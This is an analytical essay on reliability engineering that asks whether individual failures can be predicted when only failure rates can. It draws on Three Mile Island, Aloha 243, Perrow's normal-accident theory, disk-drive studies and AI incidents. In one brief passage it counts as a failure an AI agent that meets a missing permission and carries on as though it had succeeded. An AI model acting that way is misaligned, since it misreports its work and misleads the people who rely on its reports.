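# Predicting and avoiding failures: what the unpredictability of individual failures means for AI reliability engineering

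## What does it mean to predict a failure?

Reliability engineering studies how long, how often and under what conditions a system works. Engineers now apply it to AI systems such as image classifiers, self-driving cars and agents (language models that carry out tasks by using software tools). After an AI failure, people often ask whether anybody predicted it and, if so, why nobody stopped it. The answer depends on how specific the prediction was. One person may predict that an agent will sometimes delete the wrong file, another that it will do so once in a thousand tasks, and a third that it will do so this afternoon in the accounts folder. All three have predicted a failure, but only the third knew enough to prevent it just by keeping the agent out of that folder for the afternoon.

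### Failure, fault and reliability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event that occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it similarly as "loss of ability to perform as required". To apply either definition, someone must decide what correct service is. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows its specification exactly but the specification itself was wrong.

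Much of the work of predicting failures in AI systems is deciding what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, include unauthorised actions and privacy breaches even when the final output is right, as well as correct answers that follow from invalid reasoning. They count it as a success when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a human. A team that looked only at final answers would count a different number of failures in the same logs. Describing failures by what an observer could see also helps. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a language model to name the main failure in each record of an agent session, with instructions to write "modified the wrong file" rather than "failed to understand the task". Under the same instructions, an agent that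 runs into a missing permission has failed if it carries on as though it had succeeded, but not if it reports the problem.

A fault is a defect in a system that can cause a failure under certain conditions. For example, billing software might have a date routine that mishandles 29 February. The defect can sit in the program for years without effect, and Avižienis and colleagues would call it dormant. On the leap day it becomes active and puts a wrong date into memory, which they would call an error. The failure comes when an invoice goes out with the wrong due date, though many errors never reach the customer. In Electropedia's entry *fault* (2015), a fault is instead the state of being unable to perform, which a failure can bring about. Treating the fault as the cause suits software better, because software does not wear out.

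Electropedia's entry *reliability* (2015) gives the standard definition of reliability: the ability to do what is required without a failure, over a stated interval and "under given conditions". NIST, the US standards institute, uses nearly the same wording for AI systems in its AI Risk Management Framework. Engineers express this ability as a probability. Electropedia allows the interval to be measured in operating cycles or distance as well as clock time, and Pan and colleagues propose miles, task-hours or tool calls for AI. The exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. How best to count failures for AI remains unsettled: ISO's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2026) was still a working draft in May 2026.

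The "given conditions", or operating conditions, are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings that a reliability claim covers. Pan and colleagues include the changes in context that designers expect and any hostile conditions. If an agent fails one task in a hundred on English invoices in a test folder, its failure rate on German contracts in a live folder is still unknown. A change to the prompt, the model or a tool can also make earlier evidence out of date, and Pan and colleagues say engineers should then retest whatever the change affects.

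### Class, rate and instance

A failure class is a kind of failure described in general terms, such as "the agent deletes data that the user told it to keep". A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. A failure instance is one particular failure, with its time, place and causes.

In established practice, engineers mostly predict classes of failure and their rates. Avižienis and colleagues divide what they call fault forecasting into a qualitative part, in which engineers identify and rank the ways a system can fail, and a quantitative part, in which they estimate probabilities. Their scheme does not include a category for forecasting the next failure. Specifications likewise set an acceptable frequency and severity of failures for stated classes of fault in a stated environment.

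Knowing that a class of failure exists is not enough to work out its rate. Pan and colleagues cite Air Canada's chatbot, which gave out wrong information about bereavement fares. The case proves that the class exists, but nobody can calculate from it how often the chatbot went wrong, because the story doesn't include the number of conversations. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use incident reports to sort causes, not to compute rates.

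Knowing an agent's failure rate lets us predict roughly how many tasks it will fail, but not which ones. Suppose an agent does 10,000 independent tasks and has a 1% chance of failing each one. The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from 100, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. About 95% of such batches will have between 80 and 120 failures, a forecast good enough for a manager to set a repair budget.

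The same manager cannot predict which tasks will fail. Every task has the same 1% chance of failing, so the best guess for each is that it will succeed. That guess is right 99% of the time but never identifies a failure. A reviewer who checks 100 of the tasks at random can expect to catch one of the hundred or so failures. The timing of the next failure is also hard to predict. Failures are 100 tasks apart on average, yet there is a 37% chance that the next 100 tasks will all succeed. Running more tasks improves only the forecast of the total. Over a million tasks, the expected number of failures is 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 100, so the typical error shrinks from 10% of the total to 1%, but each task still has a 1% chance of failing.

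This example depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose instead that one shared cause, such as an expired password, has a 1% chance of making the whole batch fail, and that nothing else ever goes wrong. The expected number of failures is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 995. On average, 99 batches in 100 have no failures and the other has 10,000, so a budget for 120 repairs would be far too small for the bad batch.

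The assumption of equal chances also matters. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 tasks involve handwritten scans, and that the agent fails a fifth of these but none of the others. The overall failure rate is again 1%, but a reviewer who checks the 500 scans will catch every failure. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which six self-driving systems all have an average score of 62.5%. A simple formula based on how much the road winds predicts one system's results well, and the thickness of the fog predicts another's. Two of the six show no simple pattern, and perhaps no pattern at all. How well someone can predict individual results therefore depends on what they know about each task beyond the average.

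It is possible to predict a failure without predicting in detail what the system will do. People who ask a language model for a marketing speech generally want wording they could not have written themselves. They may be happy not to know the words in advance but still want to know whether the speech will be offensive.

### "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X"

Probably the broadest prediction of AI failure in the literature is that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) draw this generalisation in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* from a list of sixteen failures between 1959 and 2016, starting with a "General Problem Solver" that could not solve real-world problems and ending with a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter. They admit that it may seem trivial but defend it as a tool for predicting failures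 of systems that do not yet exist. For example, they predict that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in a way that a real doctor would not, and that a Mars robot will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater.

This generalisation is weak as an induction, because a list of failures alone cannot show that every system fails. *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), a later journal version, presents the collection as a first attempt at a public data set. Arithmetic supports the generalisation much better. If a system has the same chance p of failing each task, independently, its reliability over n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p above zero, this falls towards zero as n grows, so the system will almost certainly fail eventually. The agent with the 1% chance has a reliability of 99% over one task, 37% over a hundred and about 0.004% over a thousand.

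This generalisation isn't a logical truth, though. If engineers repaired a system so fast that its chance of failure was 1/4 on the first task, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the chance that it never failed would be exactly one half. I doubt any real repair programme keeps up that pace for long, so the generalisation probably holds in practice.

The generalisation that every AI system eventually fails gives an engineer little to act on. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each task will fail eventually, but it needs about 693,000 tasks to reach even odds of a first failure, while an agent with a 1% chance needs 69. The generalisation covers both, although a hospital might reasonably buy the first and refuse the second. Because it sets no date, no run of successes could refute it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write of security systems that if yours has not failed,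 you should "just wait longer". The generalisation also leaves out the operating conditions, severity and cause of the failure.

The general rule is still useful, because engineers who don't assume that an AI system will never fail have a reason to provide backups and people who can take over. The sample predictions are more useful to an engineer. The one about the Mars robot includes a cause and a consequence, which an engineer can use to set a limit on slopes or map forbidden ground. From the one about AI doctors, an engineer can learn that checks designed around human mistakes may miss the machine's.

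Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also predict that AI failures will become more frequent and serious as systems grow more capable, and they see an exponential trend in their timeline. But the timeline doesn't adjust for how much AI was in use. People used far more AI in 2016 than in 1959, so the count could have risen even if the failure rate stayed steady or fell. The list also includes only the first occurrence of each failure, so it records new kinds of failure but is a poor guide to how often any of them happens.

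### Foreseeable and preventable

A failure is foreseeable if somebody could have predicted it, at a stated level of detail, with the knowledge available before the event. It is preventable if a measure available before the event could have stopped it. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) separates these two properties, which people often confuse. It calls a failure accidental if nobody foresaw it or reasonably could have, and negligent if nobody foresaw it but somebody could have. It has further labels for failures that somebody caused on purpose. It grades how hard a failure was to prevent on a separate four-grade scale, from "trivially preventable" to "unpreventable", and states that the two scales are independent.

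If each scale has only two values, there are four combinations, and all of them turn up in ordinary life.

| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | A bath overflows because someone left the tap running and went to answer the phone. | A forecast storm cuts off a street's electricity, and the residents can only get candles ready. |
| **Not foreseeable** | A toddler posts the car keys down a floor vent. A high hook by the door would have kept them out of reach. | A sinkhole opens under a parked car on a street with no history of subsidence. |

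People tend to overlook failures that are hard to foresee but preventable, and Scott and Yampolskiy classify several real cases this way. An Amazon Alexa device recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the owner's contacts, which they class as accidental and preventable with some difficulty. A typing error in a game's code made a computer opponent much too easy to beat, which they class as accidental and trivially preventable. By contrast, they class the failure of image software that labelled black people as gorillas as negligent, meaning that somebody could have foreseen it, but preventable only with great difficulty.

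They concede that these judgements are partly subjective, and some do look arguable. They class Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users and turned racist within hours, as an accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. That seems right for the specific instance, since nobody could have known which users would write what. But it seems wrong to me for the class of failure, because a designer could have worked out beforehand that a program that learns from anonymous strangers will learn abuse from some of them. The same distinction applies to the toddler, since any parent could have foreseen that small children make off with keys, even though nobody foresaw the floor vent.

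Calling a failure "foreseeable" means little without saying how detailed the prediction had to be. If Yampolskiy's generalisation that a system "will eventually fail" counts as foresight, every AI failure since 2016 was foreseeable and none can be called "accidental". But if foresight requires predicting the specific failure, hardly any were foreseeable, and certainly not what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several small failures interact in ways that nobody expected.

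The level of detail in a prediction also determines what anyone can do about the failure. Someone who knows only that the agent may delete files it should keep can remove its permission to delete or require it to ask first. Someone who knows only that it fails 1% of tasks can hire enough people to correct 120 failures, or decide not to use it. Holding back only the task that will fail requires a prediction about that particular task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also connects prediction with action in its account of legal liability, which applies where a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. On that account, a harm can be foreseeable even if the designers didn't foresee it, as long as some available and diligent method could have predicted it. A review of a failure should therefore ask how detailed a prediction was and what measures it made possible,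 because asking only whether anyone predicted the failure is too vague.

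## Why are individual failures in complex systems hard to predict?

When an agent works through thousands of independent tasks, chance alone can make its next failure hard to predict. Failures in power stations and airliners are also hard to predict because the parts of these systems affect one another. This interaction underlies Charles Perrow's idea of normal accidents, where "normal" means inevitable rather than common. He developed the idea after an accident at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that normal accidents are "bound to occur" in some systems, even well-run ones, and that nobody can foresee the particular accident.

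### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, water under pressure carried heat from the reactor's core to steam generators, where a second supply of water boiled to drive the turbine. Early on 28 March 1979 that second supply failed, probably because a faulty valve had let water into the equipment that purified it. Backup pumps should have taken over, but workers had closed two valves for a routine test and forgotten to reopen them. A tag hanging on the control panel hid a light that would have shown the mistake. As the pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to lower it and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed because it tracked the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

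The operators now had contradictory readings. Pressure was low in the core but high and rising in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. They feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can cause serious damage, so they cut the emergency cooling to about half. Water was still escaping, and with less coming in, the core overheated. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, about half an hour in, sensors at the core's outlet went past the top of their range, 700°F, and the staff blamed broken instruments. That was plausible, because other instruments really were failing that morning. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind.

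Each of these failures was ordinary. Operators testified that in a plant with one or two thousand valves, they expected to find one or two in the wrong position occasionally. Perrow blames the accident on the way the failures combined, which he traces to two properties of the plant. His 1981 essay more or less treats them as one, but his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* separates them (Downer 2010, *Anatomy of a Disaster*). A system has interactive complexity if its parts affect one another in ways that people don't expect and can't easily see. It has tight coupling if those effects spread quickly and automatically, leaving little slack for anyone to intervene.

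Many systems have only one of these properties. An assembly line is tightly coupled, since one broken station stops the whole line, but the cause is easy to see. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so problems in the sociology department have little effect on the physics department. Perrow classes nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes for other firms' designs. Interactive complexity makes an accident hard to predict, while tight coupling mostly makes it hard to stop, because the operators have so little time to work out what is happening.

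### Counting the combinations

Suppose a system has 100 parts, each of which either works or fails. Engineers can easily study 100 single failures. But the parts form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2), 161,700 sets of three and 3,921,225 sets of four. A team that tested one combination a minute, day and night, would finish the pairs in three and a half days, the sets of three in 112 days and the sets of four in about seven and a half years. With 1,000 parts, there are over 41 billion sets of four, which would take about 79,000 years to test. These counts also ignore timing, and any four failures can happen in 24 different orders.

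Most of these combinations are harmless, so counting them all exaggerates the problem. Perrow writes that most things that go wrong do not matter, and engineers can rule out many combinations because the parts have no effect on one another. But a few dangerous combinations are very hard to find by chance. If only four of the 3.9 million sets of four are dangerous, a team that tests 10,000 sets at random has about a 1% chance of finding any of them. Engineers who understand how the parts interact will do better than random testing, but in an interactively complex system they lack that understanding.

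Downer describes the result as a system with a billion possible accidents, each of them a billion-to-one coincidence. If the coincidences are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 63%, so it can be reasonable to expect an accident without having any idea which one it will be. Perrow likewise predicted a rate for accidents that he considered individually unforeseeable. He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, and he expected about sixteen more over the next 400 plant-years of operation, or one for every 25. It is hard to say whether he was right, because "near accident" could cover a great deal.

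### The failures that designers leave behind

Designers fix many of the failures they foresee, so the failures that remain are more likely to be ones they missed. Suppose a new machine can fail in 100 equally likely ways, and its designers foresee 80 of them and fix 75 of those. They missed 20 of the 25 that remain, so 80% of the machine's later failures will come as a surprise, even though its designers foresaw 80% of what could go wrong. A history full of surprising accidents is therefore poor evidence that engineers lack foresight.

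Operator training can have a similar effect. According to Perrow, nuclear operators trained for accidents the plant's designers anticipated, usually with a single major cause. They did not practise for accidents with several causes, because the number of possible combinations was "nearly limitless". So the operators were best prepared for the accidents that the plant's design already guarded against. When something else happened, they tended to interpret it as one of the accidents they knew.

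This selection argument assumes that people fix what they foresee, but they often don't. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted a backup system for emergency shutdown in newer reactor designs, but decided not to require one in existing reactors because fitting it would cost too much. The cargo doors of DC-10 airliners blew open three times despite repeated warnings, and the third time everyone on board died. Perrow's critics think that Three Mile Island was a similar case of a foreseen danger left unfixed.

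### The warnings before Three Mile Island

The safety researcher Andrew Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, challenges Perrow on his central example. Much of Hopkins's evidence appears in Perrow's essay. In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency cooling. The American Nuclear Society's *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* describes the two plants and their crews as behaving almost identically for the first 20 minutes. Then an operator at Davis-Besse realised what was happening, and the accident ended without damage to the core. He had more time than his counterparts at Three Mile Island because his reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity.

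Two people also warned of the danger in writing. Michelson, an engineer at another utility, worked out that operators might see the pressurizer filling up, cut the emergency cooling and uncover the core. The nuclear regulator had his report by November 1977. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, received it the following April and took nine months to reply that it had already considered these matters. Kelley, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, had investigated Davis-Besse and urged the company to warn every plant with similar equipment. His memo went from department to department for months. When a colleague finally caught the responsible manager at the water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the colleague unsure which problem he meant.

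Perrow replies that these warnings stand out only because we know what happened next. American utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and nobody could have remembered them all in an emergency. Some of the manufacturer's experts feared that Kelley's advice would make the pressurizer fill up. The company sent the advice out anyway after the accident, but it proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed it several months later, and the company changed the instructions back to nearly what they had been. The operators in the accident also didn't know which kind of accident they were in, and they would have needed to know that before they could apply the advice.

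Perrow is right that an operator in the middle of an emergency could not have used 2,000 reports, but engineers could have read them beforehand. If each report took a day, about nine full-time engineers could have read them all in a year. At least eleven of these valves had stuck at other plants, and one had already failed in the same unit at Three Mile Island. Engineers could have noticed that pattern without hindsight. A shift supervisor also testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and stricter management could have reduced that noise.

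Downer says that a specific normal accident is very unlikely to happen twice, and that Three Mile Island might not have happened again in ten thousand years. That is probably true of the whole chain of events, including the forgotten valves and the tag over the indicator light. But a stuck valve followed by a mistaken cut in cooling had already happened once before. Whether Three Mile Island was foreseeable therefore depends on how it is described. Hopkins has the better case under the second, broader description, because somebody had foreseen the accident and the manufacturer had the warning in its files for almost a year.

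### When the engineering knowledge is wrong

In Perrow's account, engineers understand each part well enough but fail to foresee how the parts will combine. Downer adds a different kind of accident, in which the engineers' understanding of a single part is wrong. His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 on a short flight between Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. The aircraft had just climbed to 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot stretch of its fuselage tore away. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died and 65 people were injured.

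Boeing had designed the aircraft to prevent this. Strips called tear straps divided its metal skin into ten-inch panels, so that a crack would turn when it reached a strap and the skin would flap open, letting the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. The engineers expected the worst rips to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised part of a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles in the aircraft's intended life, and found no major cracks.

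The aircraft that failed differed from the ones tested. Boeing had built it in 1969 with a glue that didn't bond its metal sheets properly, and it had spent years in warm, salty air. Salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and stressed the rivets. Tiny cracks then formed around a row of rivet holes and joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, too quickly for routine inspections to catch. Engineers had believed such cracks grew slowly.

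Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by an engineering assumption that proves false even though people had good reasons to believe it. Such accidents can happen in systems that are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Downer expects more of them where designers use new materials or methods, because there is less experience to correct their mistakes. He also expects them to recur, since every aircraft built on the same false assumption has the same weakness. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954 because stress gathered at the corners of their square windows. The first fell into the sea, and investigators couldn't work out the cause before the second broke up. But engineers can learn from epistemic accidents. They changed how they inspect ageing aircraft after Aloha, and Downer, writing in 2010, knew of no similar accident since.

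The Aloha accident may have been foreseeable. The official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, though the airline insisted that it had met every requirement. The industry already knew that the skins of some early 737s tended to crack, and engineers could have asked how salt water would affect the metal without the benefit of hindsight. Downer's answer is that any test leaves something out, and that engineers must rely on their existing theories to decide what they can safely omit. This is convincing about tests in general and about the way the cracks joined up, which surprised the experts, but less convincing about salt.

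### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and called them high-reliability organisations. The success of these organisations looks like a counterexample to Perrow, who thought that such systems made impossible demands on management. He argued that people on the spot must be free to act because problems are unpredictable, but that somebody at the centre must keep control because effects spread quickly. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), high-reliability organisations leave decisions to the people on the spot but train everyone in the same goals and habits, often through simulation, so that independent decisions still fit together.

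Perrow's defenders can reply that a good record doesn't rule out a future accident. Williams and Yampolskiy report that Samir Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation may start out careful, but its staff find shortcuts, and after years without an accident the shortcuts feel normal. If an emergency then forces everyone to work closely together again, they are out of practice. On this account, the accidents Perrow describes may happen after a long decline from the good years that the high-reliability researchers describe.

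Shrivastava and colleagues also remark that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident is likely to take longer to happen than the system will last. For example, a plant that has a normal accident once every 10,000 years on average and runs for 40 years has a 99.6% chance of never having one. Perrow would still be right that an accident is inevitable in the long run, but this would have little practical importance for the plant's owners.

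High-reliability organisations catch small problems before they grow, but this doesn't mean they can predict the next failure. Williams and Yampolskiy quote the physician Richard Cook, who wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that "people continuously create safety". Cook also held that complex systems are inherently hazardous, and the two claims are compatible. If staff are always correcting small faults, whether a fault becomes an accident depends partly on who is on shift and what they notice, which even a designer with perfect drawings of the machine couldn't predict. The record of these organisations is therefore evidence that people can prevent many failures without foreseeing them individually. Hopkins is not persuaded by either school, and in *Issues in safety science* he describes the theory of high-reliability organisations as problematic too.

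### Can anyone test the theory?

If a system has an accident, Perrow's supporters can count it as confirmation, and if it doesn't, they can say the accident is still to come. Partly for this reason, Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable. The claim that every AI system will eventually fail has the same weakness. Silvast and Kelman also point out that an analyst can often decide whether an accident was normal by choosing where the system ends. At Three Mile Island, if the system is only the plant, its operators met a combination of failures their training had not covered, but if it includes the manufacturer and the regulator, people in the system had a written description of the mechanism more than a year in advance.

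Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its terms badly and offers little help to policymakers. Downer agrees that it covers few accidents but doesn't see this as a fault. Perrow himself denied that the Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters were normal accidents. Downer also thinks governments can learn from the theory that the only certain protection against a normal accident is not to build the system. The complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Williams and Yampolskiy, who use the theory, concede that complexity is "ultimately subjective", because a process that confuses a beginner can seem straightforward to someone with experience. If so, people can make a system less complex in Perrow's sense just by learning more about it, and some of its accidents will become foreseeable.

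Silvast and Kelman would still teach Perrow's theory, arguing that people keep building dangerous systems as though it were false. Researchers could also test a version of it. If Perrow is right, systems with high complexity and tight coupling should have more accidents per year of operation than similar systems without them. The researchers would have to rate the systems before looking at their accident records, or the ratings would be of little use.

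### Warning signs before abrupt change

A different objection comes from research on sudden changes in ecosystems and the climate, which has found that some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Suppose that random shocks of a typical size hit a system every hour, and that a fraction *a* of any disturbance remains an hour later. The system's typical distance from its normal state is then 1/√(1 − *a*²) times the size of a shock. This is about 1.15 times if half of each disturbance remains after an hour, and about 7 times if 99% remains. Someone who watched the fluctuations grow could tell that the system was losing its stability without knowing why.

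This works only if the system weakens gradually and the weakness shows up in something that people measure. Aluminium, for example, keeps its original strength as it fatigues until cracks begin, according to Downer. One engineer says that until then it is practically impossible to tell whether cracks will start tomorrow or in 20 years. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a harder case in early adaptive controllers, which adjusted their own settings as they ran. These could work smoothly for a long time and then suddenly start to oscillate. The smooth running was part of the cause, because a steady signal gave the controller too little information to keep its settings accurate, and they drifted. An engineer might have noticed the drift by watching the settings, but not by watching only the output.

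Even a good warning sign of this kind shows only that some abrupt change is getting closer, not what will trigger it. That may be enough to justify shutting a system down, which is often all the operators need.

### Applying the argument to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy argue that AI makes normal accidents more likely because it makes systems harder to understand. They ask engineers to rate an AI system before it fails. The ratings for coupling and complexity combine into an accident risk that ranges from low to catastrophic. Other ratings cover how quickly the AI's output takes effect, how closely people watch it and how easily they can correct it. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend extra monitoring if the output takes effect quickly and nobody is watching. They don't compare accident rates, so their claim that AI increases normal accidents is plausible but unproven. They reviewed 92 incidents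 in a public database and found some malicious intent in only eight. This suggests that most AI failures are accidents, but it doesn't show how many came from the unexpected interactions that Perrow described.

One of their examples shows both the value and the limits of such a method. They estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner, even under malicious control, could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage, for example by knocking over furniture or driving itself down the stairs. They later added a footnote about an incident more harmful than they had thought possible, in which a similar robot tangled itself in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor and paramedics had to free her. The newspaper report they cite dates from 2015, six years before their paper, so the incident was already public knowledge.

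AI has even more combinations to consider than a power station. Researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel. A 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each of which can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion ways to change just one. But engineers can test software far more freely than a reactor. Perrow complains that nobody had tested nuclear plants with real earthquakes or falling aircraft. An AI developer can run a copy of a model millions of times and break it as often as necessary. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an experiment in which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues searched for conditions that would make a trained agent fail, and found failures that random testing would hardly ever have turned up.

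Downer's argument probably applies to AI more directly than Perrow's. He expects false assumptions to cause more accidents when a technology is new, and Williams and Yampolskiy similarly warn against widely using technologies before understanding them well. A developer who wrongly assumes that a model will behave in use as it did in testing makes the same kind of mistake as the engineers who tested a new fuselage in a dry laboratory. Since thousands of customers may run identical copies of the model, the resulting failure could recur within hours. The developer would then have many examples to learn from, but only after the failures had affected customers.

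### No list of failures is complete

Perrow calls the normal accident "unforeseeable", but his argument supports the weaker conclusion that nobody can list every way a complex system might fail. The number of combinations alone doesn't quite establish even this. If a system has a fixed set of parts, a team with enough time could in principle write down every combination of failed parts. Their list might still be incomplete, as Aloha 243 shows, because engineers decide what to include based on what they already know, and some of that may be wrong. A list of everything that could go wrong with the parts of a 737 would have left out small cracks that suddenly join up, because the engineers believed such cracks grew slowly.

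A list of possible failures can include the next one even if the list is incomplete. Michelson described the central mistake at Three Mile Island sixteen months before the operators made it. Some failures are foreseeable in even more detail. The two valves that workers had forgotten to reopen may have been closed for two days before the accident. Anyone who checked them in that time could have predicted that the backup water supply would fail when the plant next needed it, and exactly where and why. They could have prevented that failure by opening the valves, without knowing when it would happen.

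## Can failure rates be predicted when single failures cannot?

Anyone who had checked the two closed valves at Three Mile Island would have known that the backup water supply was going to fail. But an engineer responsible for a hundred thousand parts can't check them all every day, and many parts fail without warning. The engineer can still often predict how many parts will fail over a month or a year without knowing which ones.

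### The hazard rate

An item's hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that it fails now given that it has worked until now. It is written h(t) = f(t)/R(t), where R(t) is the probability that the item survives to age t and f(t) is how fast that probability is falling then. For human deaths, the hazard rate is high just after birth, low in childhood and high again in old age. Engineers often expect machinery to follow a similar pattern, which they call the bathtub curve because of its shape. Items with manufacturing defects fail early, the rest fail at a low and steady rate for some years, and then wear raises the rate again.

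In the exponential model, which engineers use for the flat bottom of the bathtub curve, the hazard rate is a constant, λ, and the probability of surviving for a time t is R(t) = e^(−λt). A pump with a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour lasts 10,000 hours on average and has a 37% chance of reaching that age. If the model holds, a pump that has run for five years is as likely to survive the next hour as a new one, so its age doesn't help predict when it will fail.

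A large group of items can fail at a steady rate even if each item's hazard rate changes a lot. Suppose a city has 10,000 street lamps whose bulbs last 1,000 days, give or take 100, and workers replace each bulb when it fails. If the bulbs' ages are well mixed, about ten will fail each day. If workers had fitted the same bulbs all on one day, hardly any would fail for the first 700 days, and then about 40 a day would fail around day 1,000. The steady rate comes from the mixture of ages and from the bulbs failing independently.

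When many independent items each add a little to the total, the number of failures in a short period roughly follows the Poisson model, in which the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average. For the lamps, the standard deviation is √10, or about 3, so between 4 and 16 bulbs will fail on about 95% of days.

The same arithmetic can turn very reliable parts into an unreliable system. AI companies train large models on clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation, and one broken part can stop the whole job. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPU clusters, cites an estimate that if a cluster has 100,000 GPUs and its network links each last five years on average, the first link failure would probably come in less than half an hour. Five years is 43,800 hours, so with one link per GPU, a link fails every 0.44 hours on average, or about every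 26 minutes. The operator can expect about 55 failures a day, usually between 40 and 70, while any particular link has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of failing that day.

### Google's disk drives

In *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population*, Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso (2007) tested how well they could predict which individual drives were about to fail, rather than only how many would. They studied more than 100,000 consumer disk drives in Google's data centres. For nine months, software on each machine collected temperatures, activity levels and the results of the drives' self-monitoring. The researchers counted a drive as failed if a technician replaced it during a repair. Technicians didn't use the self-monitoring data to decide which drives to replace, so their decisions couldn't have created a link between that data and the recorded failures.

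Drives scan their own surfaces for damage, and a drive was 39 times as likely to fail in the 60 days after its first scan error as a drive without one. Three other counts of damaged or suspect patches on the disk were also linked to a more than tenfold increase in risk. But over 56% of the drives that failed had shown none of these four signs, so even the best rule based only on these signs would have missed more than half of the failures. Adding nearly all the other signals reduced the share of failures without warning to 36%. This figure overstates the improvement, because one of the added signals was present on over 72% of all drives, including healthy ones.

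The warnings also didn't predict the timing of failures well. Over 70% of drives were still working eight months after their first scan error, so an operator who replaced every drive after its first error would mostly throw away good ones. Pinheiro and colleagues report that smaller studies had predicted up to 30% of failures, with false alarms on only about 0.2% of drives. But few drives fail, so for every 100 failures those methods would catch at most 30 and raise 20 to 43 false alarms.

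Pinheiro and colleagues concluded that drives' self-monitoring was more useful for predicting trends across a large population than for predicting individual failures. The annual failure rate also differed by age group, at about 1.7% for drives in their first year of use and over 8.6% for three-year-old drives. At those rates, a fleet of 100,000 drives would need about 1,700 replacements a year in the first case and over 8,600 in the second.

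This is weak evidence for the far end of the bathtub curve, because the older drives were also different models, and Pinheiro and colleagues think the models mattered more than age. Their evidence for early failures is better. The failure rate was noticeably higher in the first three months than over the first year, even though Google had already weeded out some bad drives by running them hard before putting them into service. However, another study they cite, by Schroeder and Gibson, found no early peak.

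Manufacturers often quoted failure rates below 2% a year, while users reported rates as high as 6%. Some of this gap comes from different definitions of failure. In one set of drives that users returned as broken, the manufacturer found nothing wrong with between 15% and 60%. Google's staff similarly saw a testing machine repeatedly pass a drive that always failed in service. A forecast based on the manufacturer's definition could therefore be accurate and still leave the user short of spare drives.

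### Failures in AI training clusters

Failure records from AI clusters show a similar mixture of useful averages and unexplained swings, but operators can plan from the averages without predicting individual failures. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, examined two and a half years of GPU errors on a large system called Delta. Contrary to common belief, the GPUs' memory went over 30 times as long between errors as the rest of their hardware, so engineers seeking the biggest improvement should start with the other hardware. Cui also projected the failures onto larger systems and found that they would need 5–20% more machines than the work itself required. Keeping each GPU available 99.9% of the time would reduce that surplus to a quarter of its size.

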